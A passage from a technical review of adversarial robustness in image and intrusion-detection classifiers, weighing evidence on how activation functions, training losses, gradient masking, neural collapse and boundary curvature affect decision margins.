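*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) found that attacks changed the predictions of tanh networks more easily than those of ReLU networks. elShehaby and Matrawy trained networks with one to five hidden layers to detect malicious traffic from up to 123 input values. They compared ReLU, tanh and ELU, a smooth activation that returns u for positive inputs u and e^u − 1 for negative ones. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD.

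On average, the attacks flipped a smaller share of correct predictions with ReLU than with tanh or ELU at every depth, and the difference was already large with a single hidden layer. The results appear only as plots, which average over perturbation sizes and numbers of inputs, and the paper does not name the training loss. Some perturbations were large. With numerical inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the limit on the change to each value went up to 0.5, which allows an L2 distance of 2.7 for 30 inputs and 5.5 for 123.

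elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, because ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs. If they are right, this undermines their conclusion that the ReLU networks are inherently robust, since masking does not move the decision boundary. All three of their attacks follow the loss gradient, so they cannot settle the matter. The high success rates against tanh and ELU are more informative, because every successful attack is a real flip. The study is therefore good evidence that tanh does not protect a network by itself, but only weak evidence that ReLU does.

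ReLU can mislead an attack, as in the earlier example where the lead is 1 − 10 max(0, u − 0.1). The slope is zero at u = 0, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move u, even though the prediction flips at u = 0.2. If the attacker computes the slope as if the unit were a softplus with sharpness α = 10, the slope at u = 0 is −2.7, which correctly shows that the lead will fall as u rises.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) observed this effect in a naturally trained ReLU network. When they used softplus slopes to compute the gradient but left the network unchanged, a one-step attack became stronger. The effect should weaken multi-step attacks less, because they recalculate the gradient as units switch on. However, ReLU also looked better under the two multi-step attacks in the intrusion-detection study, so this effect may not explain all of its advantage.

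### Natural training on photographs

Testing a network on adversarial examples made on another network avoids relying on the tested network's own gradients, which can be misleading. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports such a test for three Inception v3 networks on ImageNet. Two used ReLU, with different initial weights, and the third used ELU. The networks were apparently naturally trained, since the fast gradient sign method fooled each of them on about two-thirds of the images. The table shows the error rates on adversarial images made on the first ReLU network, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel.

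| Attack on the first ReLU network | Error of the second ReLU network | Error of the ELU network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 52% | 53% |
| Basic iterative method | 51% | 50% |
| Iterative attack towards the least likely class | 32% | 31% |

The ELU network was as easy to fool with these images as another ReLU network. Direct attacks did not show that either activation was clearly more robust. The fast gradient sign method gave error rates of 70% for ELU and 65–66% for ReLU, and the basic iterative method gave 74% for ELU and 78–79% for ReLU. The attack towards the least likely class fooled all three networks almost every time. The perturbation limit of 16/255 is large, so the two activations could still have different margins at smaller perturbation sizes.

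Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, using activations whose shape changes gradually with an adjustable number α. They ran each setting three times. PReLU returns u for positive inputs and αu for negative ones, so α = 0 gives ReLU. Two smooth families, softplus and a generalized SiLU equal to u/(1 + exp(−αu)), approach ReLU as α grows.

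PReLU networks looked more robust when α was negative, which makes the activation positive for negative inputs, but the benefit shrank when α was far below zero. At α = −1, PReLU is |u|, an even function, and Bombari and colleagues' theory links even activations to smaller gradients. For the two smooth families, robustness first rose and then fell as α increased.

Dai and colleagues used two weak attacks because they expected strong ones to defeat every naturally trained network. One was PGD with four steps, for which they recorded the smallest perturbation limit that changed the prediction, and the other was Square Attack with 1,000 queries. Both apparently used per-pixel limits, as most of the paper's experiments do. The results of the two attacks were highly correlated, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence against gradient masking. But two weak attacks can fail on the same images,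 as the experiments with the center loss showed. Repeating the measurement with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack would give a much better estimate of the margins.

### Bounded activations after natural training

Masking is a particular concern for activations that flatten out. The tent networks described earlier failed one test for it, since adversarial examples made on a ReLU network lowered their accuracy more than a direct attack did.

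*Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* compares the features of three networks: an ordinary one, one with the weight penalty and ReLU, and one with the weight penalty and a tanh feature layer. In its plots, the tanh features are the most compact and lie far from the decision boundary. The paper infers that a small change to the input is less likely to flip the tanh network's prediction. But as noted earlier, distances between features do not determine how far the input has to move to change the prediction.

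Saturation could also distort attacks on this network. A tanh feature with a value of 0.995 passes back only 1% of the gradient it receives, while a feature near zero passes back almost all of it. An attack would then mostly follow the unsaturated features, even if changing the saturated ones led to a closer boundary. Athalye and colleagues' method of replacing slopes that hinder an attack would be a suitable way to check for this distortion.

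### Adversarial training with tanh

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also tests activations in Inception v3 networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. The training attack raises the probability of the class with the lowest predicted probability. Replacing ReLU with tanh reduced clean accuracy from 77.5% to 74.5% and reduced accuracy under the same one-step attack by about 10 to 13 percentage points.

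The paper concludes that every alternative activation improved accuracy on some images from multi-step attacks. Tanh did so in only one of eight comparisons. With changes of up to 2/255, the iterative attack towards the least likely class left 35.8% accuracy with tanh and 30.2% with ReLU. At this limit the attack takes only two or three steps. The basic iterative method, which raises the loss on the correct class, left 24.5% accuracy with tanh and 28.4% with ReLU.

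Each attack gives a lower bound on the flipped fraction, so the larger of the two values is the better estimate for each network. The table shows that value, converted from accuracy in the usual way. ReLU6 is ReLU with a maximum output of 6. The decaying ReLU is r/(1 + 0.1r²), where r = max(0, u), so it peaks at about u = 3.2 and then falls towards zero.

| Limit per pixel | ReLU | Tanh | ReLU6 | Decaying ReLU |
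|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 63% | 67% | 60% | 65% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| 8/255 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 16/255 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Tanh no longer has an advantage at any size. ReLU6, which is bounded but piecewise linear, did slightly better than ReLU, so any benefit here does not come from smoothness. The decaying ReLU looks much better at 4/255, but the two attacks gave opposite results. It kept far more accuracy than ReLU under the attack towards the least likely class and less under the basic iterative method. Each attack may also have flipped images that the other missed, so the true fraction of images that can be flipped could be well above 73%.

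Tanh did worse still in an experiment with L2 perturbations. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* reports the cross-entropy of ResNet-18 networks on MNIST images that an attacker could move by up to 3.0 in L2 distance. That limit is more than twice the 1.36 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, on average, to fool a naturally trained MNIST network.

| Hidden activation | Loss on perturbed training images | Loss on perturbed test images |
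|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.106 | 0.236 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.103 | 0.348 |
| SELU, a rescaled ELU | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| ELU | 1.056 | 1.060 |
| Tanh | 13.012 | 13.099 |

A loss of 13.1 means that the tanh network was often confidently wrong, since even with ten classes, a network that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of only 2.3. The tanh network's loss was just as high on the training images, so training failed before overfitting could become a problem. The result shows that tanh can make adversarial training much harder at large L2 sizes, but not where the boundary would have been if training had succeeded, for example with a lower learning rate or with perturbations that grew gradually.

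In the intrusion-detection study, tanh networks also remained vulnerable after adversarial training. At a limit of 0.5 per input value, the attacks flipped nearly all of the correct predictions of deep, adversarially trained tanh and ELU networks, compared with more than half for the corresponding ReLU networks. The same doubts about masking in the ReLU networks apply here.

### Better gradients during adversarial training

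Smooth activations might help adversarial training by providing better gradients. Each training step uses gradients twice, first to perturb the images and then to update the weights. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to how the loss changes a short distance away. This matters most when the training attack takes a single step, because it cannot correct its direction.

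Xie and colleagues tested this idea by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack. They kept ReLU for the network's outputs but replaced its slope with that of softplus in one or both of the gradient calculations. They then measured accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

| Activation used for outputs | Slope used to perturb images | Slope used to update weights | Accuracy under PGD |
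|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | ReLU | 33.0% |
| ReLU | Softplus | ReLU | 34.5% |
| ReLU | ReLU | Softplus | 35.8% |
| ReLU | Softplus | Softplus | 36.9% |
| SiLU | SiLU | SiLU | 42.3% |

The first four networks are all ordinary ReLU networks after training, so the gain of 3.9 points must come from the weights that training found. This is the clearest evidence that smoothness can help through training.

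Using SiLU throughout added another 5.4 points. This may be because SiLU's slope is the exact gradient of a SiLU network, whereas a softplus slope only approximates that of a ReLU network. SiLU's shape may also help in some other way, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Masking by ReLU probably doesn't explain the advantage, since it would make the ReLU networks look better than they are.

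The benefit does not appear everywhere. Dai and colleagues note that another group, Gowal and colleagues, did not find the same trend on CIFAR-10.

### Less overfitting

Smooth activations may also prevent overfitting. After a certain point, further adversarial training usually improves accuracy on perturbed training images but reduces it on perturbed test images. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) studied this overfitting in ResNet-18 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They trained with 10 steps of PGD and tested with 20 steps from five random starts.

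Of the smooth activations compared, LiSHT, which is u·tanh(u), had the highest maximum second derivative, followed by GELU, Mish (another smooth function similar to ReLU) and SiLU. The table gives accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images and the flipped fractions on test images. "Best" is the point in training with the highest accuracy on perturbed validation images.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 training accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10 flipped, end | CIFAR-10 flipped, best | CIFAR-100 flipped, end | CIFAR-100 flipped, best |
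|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92% | 43% | 39% | 62% | 54% |
| ReLU | 82% | 41% | 37% | 64% | 49% |
| GELU | 65% | 40% | 37% | 60% | 47% |
| Mish | 57% | 39% | 38% | 55% | 46% |
| SiLU | 56% | 39% | 39% | 54% | 51% |

At the end of training on CIFAR-100, the flipped fraction was about 10 points lower with SiLU than with ReLU. At the best point in training, it was slightly higher with SiLU. Low curvature therefore seems to have much the same effect as stopping early. It keeps the network from fitting the perturbed training images too closely, but gives little further protection on test images.

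Smoothness is not necessary for this effect. Singla and colleagues also found no overfitting with leaky ReLU when its slopes for positive and negative inputs were similar enough, which makes the function close to linear despite its kink. LiSHT is smooth but overfitted the most. It is also even, so the theoretical advantage of even activations did not produce lower flipped fractions here.

These results may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Activations that resist overfitting have an advantage when every network is trained for the same long time, but not when each network is evaluated at its best point in training.

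### How sharp the bend should be

Standard SiLU and softplus bend gradually, and several studies suggest that adversarial training works better with a sharper bend. In the 2022 published version of their paper, Dai and colleagues repeated their comparison of activation shapes on adversarially trained networks. They used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested the networks with AutoAttack.

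ReLU kept about 48% accuracy under attack, SiLU 47.5% and standard softplus 44%. With larger values of α, the SiLU and softplus families both exceeded 49%, but accuracy fell again when α was very large. Changing ReLU's behaviour on negative inputs made it worse. With natural training and weak attacks, however, positive outputs on negative inputs had appeared to help.

Yu and colleagues found a larger gain from an activation function with a sharper bend. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a more elaborate form of adversarial training called DAJAT, and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

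| Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Flipped fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 78.39% | 43.11% | 45% |
| SiLU | 82.53% | 48.08% | 42% |
| ReLU | 85.23% | 51.37% | 40% |
| GELU | 84.88% | 51.69% | 39% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 86.65% | 54.57% | 37% |
| Generalized SiLU, α = 14 | 87.24% | 54.79% | 37% |

The last two rows use a largest second derivative of 7, within the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues recommend. They chose 7 after trying many other values, with one training run per setting, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. But the results followed similar curves for neighbouring values of α and for different activation families with the same curvature, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

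Dai and colleagues' results give some independent support for the recommended range. When α was trainable, it ended at 9.4 and 10.9 for the generalized SiLU in two architectures, and at 27.3 and 39.8 for softplus. These values give largest second derivatives of 4.7, 5.5, 6.8 and 9.9, all within the range. But when α was fixed in advance, the best value was only about 5, which gives a largest second derivative of 2.5 for the generalized SiLU. The evidence for a sharper bend than standard SiLU's is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact range.

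Changing α does not change which functions a softplus or generalized SiLU network can represent. Any consistent difference in robustness between a gradual and a sharp bend must therefore come from which function training finds.

Two more of Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the training process matters. One of their activations multiplies ReLU's output by an adjustable number. The multiplier does not change which functions the network can represent, yet it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points. The adjustable smooth activations gained only 0.8 to 1.2 points over ReLU on the same network, so optimization or chance could produce gains of that size.

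The other sign comes from an activation they call PSSiLU, u(σ(αu) − β)/(1 − β), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). With six million extra synthetic training images, it beat ReLU by 4.5 points on ResNet-18 and by 2.7 points on a Wide ResNet. In the 2021 version, training reduced β to zero, which turns PSSiLU into the generalized SiLU. Yet the ResNet-18 that started with PSSiLU did 3.0 points better than one that used the generalized SiLU from the start. Most of the gain on ResNet-18 therefore seems to depend on how the parameters changed during training.

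The two versions of the paper give conflicting results even for standard SiLU. On the Wide ResNet without the extra images, SiLU beat ReLU by 1.5 points in the 2021 version but trailed it by 3.6 points in the 2022 version. The 2022 text still reports a 2.28-point gain for PSSiLU over ReLU in this setting. That figure matches the 2021 results, but the 2022 table shows a loss of about 0.5 points.

### Sensitivity to the training recipe

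In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined how the comparison depends on training settings. They compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU in residual networks of many sizes, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They again limited perturbations to 8/255 per pixel, and trained the networks with TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

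They first tuned weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, separately for each activation. After 100 passes through the data, ReLU did better than the smooth activations in most combinations of dataset and network size. They also tested a longer recipe on CIFAR-10, with 400 passes and weight averaging. Under this recipe, the smooth activations began to help, and SiLU in particular beat ReLU.

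Huang and colleagues also found that, with smooth activations, it was essential to exempt batch normalization's adjustable scale and shift from weight decay. This is likely because the scale controls how widely a unit's inputs spread, and shrinking it moves a smooth unit's inputs into the region around zero where the unit is almost linear. ReLU has no such region, because shrinking its input only shrinks its output by the same factor.

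If this explanation is right, weight decay accounts for part of the difference between activations in some comparisons. A training recipe tuned for ReLU could put SiLU at a disadvantage, and a sharper bend could compensate when weight decay makes the activation's inputs too small. This may be why the best α differs between studies.

### Why the gains do not carry over to natural training

None of these gains shows that a naturally trained smooth network is harder to flip than a naturally trained ReLU network. In adversarial training, a smooth activation can produce more harmful training images and better weight updates in response to them. Natural training has no attack to improve. It still uses gradients to update the weights, but those updates only have to reduce the loss on clean images and need not lengthen the margins.

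In the gradient experiment by Xie and colleagues, the most robust and least robust ReLU networks had the same activation, so one cannot infer a network's margins from its activation alone. Dai and colleagues' results for negative inputs were also opposite for the two kinds of training, although the attacks differed in strength as well.

The gains under adversarial training are mostly a few points at a perturbation size of 8/255. At that size, strong attacks change a naturally trained network's prediction on essentially every image, so a smooth activation could make a difference to natural training only at much smaller sizes, which these experiments did not test. Gains under a per-pixel limit also may not carry over to L2 perturbations. Dai and colleagues report in their 2021 version that adjustable smooth activations often beat ReLU under L2 attacks too, but again after adversarial training.

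Two experiments would help separate the effects. The first is to train pairs of networks on clean data, differing only in their activation, and measure their L2 margins with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker should try computing gradients for the ReLU network with both ReLU and softplus slopes, and should test each network's adversarial examples on the other. The second is to take an adversarially trained network with a sharp softplus and replace the softplus with ReLU without changing the weights. If its clean accuracy and the fraction of inputs flipped by strong attacks stayed nearly the same, the robustness would lie in the weights, and the smooth activation would have mattered only during training.

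## Measurements inside trained networks that test the explanations

Attacks can show that one network's predictions are easier to change than another's, but they rarely show why. To test the proposed causes, researchers have measured Lipschitz constants, gradients, the arrangement of features and other properties of trained networks. Such a measurement supports an explanation only if it varies with the margin, and most of these do not by themselves.

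### Gap and gradient together

The first-order estimate of the margin is the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient. Changing the loss or activation can change both, so a larger gap or a smaller gradient norm is evidence of a larger margin only if the other quantity has not changed enough to offset it.

Both numbers must also come from the same image, because averages can hide large differences. Consider two networks and two images:

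| | Logit gap | Gradient norm | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, first image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network A, second image | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Network B, first image | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Network B, second image | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

In both networks, the gap and the gradient norm each average 5. If the estimates are accurate, a perturbation of length 0.5 flips neither image in network A and one of the two in network B.

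Even the ratio for a single image can be misleading if the gradient changes between the image and the boundary, as in the earlier tanh(5u) example.

### Lipschitz constants

Saito and Roy compared the weights of their two softmax networks, which differed only in the loss. For each convolutional layer, they calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the largest singular value, which is the most that the layer's linear map can stretch any input. The network trained with squared error had consistently smaller bounds, by up to a factor of three. Saito and Roy took this as support for their hypothesis that squared error makes networks more robust to small perturbations.

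They rely on an inequality from earlier work. If an attacker may move each input by ε, the average loss under attack is at most

ordinary loss + λΛε,

where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and Λ that of the network. This limits how far the loss can rise, but the two networks have different losses and different values of λ. A smaller Λ therefore does not imply that fewer predictions flip.

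Squared error also tends to produce smaller logit gaps than cross-entropy. On raw outputs with one-hot targets, squared error holds the gap near 1, while cross-entropy keeps increasing it. Saito and Roy applied squared error after softmax, which sets no finite target for the logits, but the gradient of this loss shrinks faster than cross-entropy's as the gap grows. If gradient descent acted directly on the gap of a two-class network, the gap after t steps would be roughly log t with cross-entropy and half that with squared error on softmax outputs.

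A classifier with a single input u shows why this matters. Take an image at u = 0.5 and three possible functions for the lead of the correct class:

| Lead of the correct class | Lipschitz constant | Gap at u = 0.5 | Position of the boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6u | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2u | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2u − 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The function in the second row has one third the Lipschitz constant of the function in the first row and the same margin of 0.5. The third function has the same Lipschitz constant as the second, but its margin is less than half as large.

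Bounds on single layers are even weaker evidence, because a layer's bound could fall threefold while the network computed essentially the same function. In a ReLU network, dividing a layer's weights and biases by three and multiplying the next layer's weights by three leaves every output unchanged. The standard DenseNet also uses batch normalization, which cancels a change in the scale of the convolution before it.

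Lipschitz constants are more informative when the gap is fixed. Among networks that all fit the same targets exactly, a smaller constant for the whole network guarantees a larger training margin. Nar and Sastry use the constant this way in their theorem for squared error. To compare squared error with cross-entropy, Saito and Roy would have needed to divide each test image's gap by its gradient norm in both networks.

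### Input gradients

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues report that the size of the loss gradient predicts vulnerability very well. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, using gradient penalties or adversarial examples of varying strength, then attacked each network with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range. When they plotted the share of changed predictions against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell on nearly the same curve regardless of training method.

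This is good evidence that stronger regularization works largely by reducing gradients. But all these networks used ReLU and cross-entropy, so the evidence does not justify using gradient norms to compare losses. The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks when a network merely becomes more confident.

They prove that, for ReLU networks with the usual random initial weights, the L2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on the number of input values, d, while the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows like √d. These results depend little on the architecture and agree with the theorems on random networks described earlier.

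To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained similar networks at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but without strong regularization the average L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d. The networks also became more vulnerable to per-pixel changes as image size increased.

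Copying pixels need not make a classifier more vulnerable. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel has 64 copies. A network could average the copies and then classify the small image as before. The smallest L2 perturbation that shifts this average by a given amount changes all 64 copies by that amount, so the L2 margins would be eight times as long and the L1 norm of the gradient would not grow. Naturally trained networks did not learn this solution. With strong enough adversarial training, vulnerability no longer depended on image size, as if the network had first shrunk the images to their original size.

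The experiment therefore shows that natural training can leave margins much shorter than they have to be, given the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not vary the loss or the activation function, so the experiment cannot show whether cross-entropy or ReLU is responsible.

They also found that, as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the difference was larger for larger images. Test accuracy kept improving while the networks became easier to attack, so stopping early acted as a defence. Many theorems concern only training margins, but these results suggest that a loss that moves the boundary away from training images may not do the same for test images.

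### Low-rank and collapsed features

Nar and colleagues attribute small margins partly to the low rank of the features in the last hidden layer. Besides the network with rank-2 features mentioned earlier, they trained one network with the Adam optimizer and another with batch normalization. In both, the first 20 of 84 principal components captured almost all the variation in the features. All three networks used cross-entropy, so the measurements do not show that another loss would produce features of higher rank.

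A pattern called neural collapse gives good reason to expect low rank under both losses. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). When training continues after the network has fitted every training image, the last-layer features of each class gather around their mean. The class means, once the overall mean is subtracted, form a simplex, like the targets that Hu and colleagues use for squared error. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), the final layer's weight vectors also line up with the class means, and the network in effect predicts the class with the nearest mean.

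With two classes, fully collapsed features are two points, which span at most two dimensions. Neural collapse therefore predicts a rank of 2 for Nar and colleagues' two-class network. Hu and colleagues note that Han, Papyan and Donoho later found neural collapse under squared error too, so low rank cannot easily explain why one loss would give larger margins than the other.

Collapse also weakens the argument that the center loss helps by pulling each class's features together, because cross-entropy eventually does this too, at least on the training images and relative to the distance between classes.

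Collapsed networks can be easy to fool even though their classes are as far apart in feature space as the geometry allows, so distances between features do not determine the margins. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, using two image networks trained with cross-entropy. After the features of the CIFAR-10 training images had collapsed, they attacked those same images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and every targeted attack succeeded. The features moved from the mean of the correct class to within a small angle of the mean of a wrong class, although any two class means were about 96 degrees apart. Random noise of similar size barely affected the arrangement. L2 attacks of size 0.5 led to similar conclusions.

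They also looked for collapse in networks that resist attacks, using both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

| Training | Features of training images collapse | Network resists small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Yes, but only if the images are clean | No |
| Adversarial | Yes, for clean and perturbed images | To a large extent |
| TRADES | No | To a large extent |

Feature collapse is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. It also occurs on training images but not on test images, and the flipped fraction depends on the test images.

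Papyan and colleagues reported a link between collapse and robustness, but it is weak evidence that collapse lengthens margins. They ran DeepFool on 100 test images per network, both when the network first fitted all its training data and at the end of training. The perturbations grew between these two points, and the robustness measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few networks probably account for most of the gain. Collapse progressed over the same period, but so did every other effect of long training. DeepFool can also overestimate margins severalfold, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that long training made networks more vulnerable.

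Measurements in earlier layers suggest that small perturbations become large ones in the later layers. In naturally trained networks, Su and colleagues found that attacked images were arranged much like clean images in the early layers and differed only later. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean in an early layer was still about 40% accurate on the attacked images. But the attacks targeted the full network, and an attack aimed at the early-layer classifier might well have reduced its accuracy much further.

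In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained tanh networks one layer at a time, using a penalty in each layer to keep the ratio of between-class to within-class feature distance close to a chosen value slightly above 1. Full collapse would make this ratio infinite. The networks kept more accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and random noise than a network trained in the usual way. Ren and colleagues link this to the spectrum of the features (the variation along each principal component), which fell off faster beyond the largest components than in the ordinary network.

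The spectrum describes how features vary across images, not how far they move when an attacker changes one image. Ren and colleagues did not measure L2 distances to the decision boundary. A one-step attack is also a poor test for tanh networks, because saturated units can mask the gradient it relies on. The experiment does not isolate the effect of tanh, since the whole training procedure changed.

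All these feature measurements are limited because a network can have a wide margin in its last hidden layer but a very small one in the input space, as Nar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Confidence

Networks trained with squared error tend to give more accurate probabilities. Hu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images but right about 80% of them, that group has an error of 0.1.

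| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.028 | 0.0097 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.094 | 0.068 |

A well-calibrated network can still be vulnerable to small perturbations, because calibration is measured only on unperturbed images. If a network classifies 95% of images correctly and always reports 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated however close the images are to the decision boundary. In a two-class network, 95% confidence corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. The estimated margin is this gap divided by the gradient norm, so it is 2.94 if the norm is 1 and about 0.1 if the norm is 30.

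Calibration also depends on how one converts the outputs into probabilities, a choice that does not affect the decision boundary or the margins. Hu and colleagues used the linear formula for p̂ given earlier. If they had treated those estimates as logits and applied softmax, the confidence for a perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 image would have been only 0.23. With an accuracy of 95%, the calibration error would then have been about 0.7 instead of 0.0097.

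The attacks on the two CIFAR-10 networks confirm that a network's confidence poorly predicts its vulnerability. Training with squared error cut the calibration error by almost two-thirds, but lowered the fraction of predictions that AutoAttack flipped at 2/255 by only 1.4 percentage points.

### Distance and curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues made the most direct of these measurements by searching for the boundary itself. They compared naturally and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations.

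The first perturbation gives an estimate of the margin. Their accuracy figures for ResNet-50 convert into the following flipped fractions:

| L2 size | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 97% |

The median margin was slightly above 0.1 with natural training and between 0.5 and 1 with adversarial training. The search may have missed shorter perturbations, so the true margins could be smaller.

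Architecture made little difference to the distances in naturally trained networks. Among adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had longer distances than ResNet-50, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between natural and adversarial training. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues repeated training from five random starting points. The distance for a given image varied less between runs than distances varied between images within one run.

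The later perturbations test whether the network is locally linear. If all ten logits were linear functions of the input, the correct class would have nine flat boundaries with the others. If pixel values were also unlimited, an exact search could find at most nine perpendicular perturbations, because any direction perpendicular to those nine would run parallel to every boundary. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. In the naturally trained ResNet-50, the tenth had a length of at most 0.25 for 89% of the images. The boundary must therefore bend, or the logits must change slope, within a short distance of most images. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that trained networks are fragile because they are too linear, although the network could still be nearly linear along the shortest path to the boundary.

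The bending of the decision boundary was measured for 50 images using principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. At every boundary point examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant.

However, the curvature of a decision boundary does not determine its distance from the data. A linear classifier's boundary is flat but can still pass very close to the data. Because adversarial training changed both curvature and distance, the comparison cannot show that the flatter boundary caused the larger margins.

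The study provides little evidence about activations. The curvature formula uses second derivatives, so it would miss the bends at a ReLU network's kinks. To avoid this, Paiton and colleagues trained new networks with ELU for the curvature measurements. They describe ELU as twice differentiable, which is true except at zero, where its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0.

They report that using ELU had little impact on accuracy with or without attacks. This fits the view that smoothness alone changes little, but for naturally trained networks, accuracy under attack is informative only at very small perturbation sizes. At an L2 size of 0.5, the naturally trained ResNet-50 already misclassified every image, so changing the activation could have halved or doubled its typical margin without affecting the measured accuracy.

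The distance search does not need second derivatives, so it could compare ReLU with tanh, or cross-entropy with squared error, in otherwise identical networks. It would need many more images to detect small effects. With 100 images, a flipped fraction near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the biggest difference Hu and colleagues found between the losses under AutoAttack. The search also uses cross-entropy to find the boundary, so for a fair comparison of losses it should use differences between logits instead.
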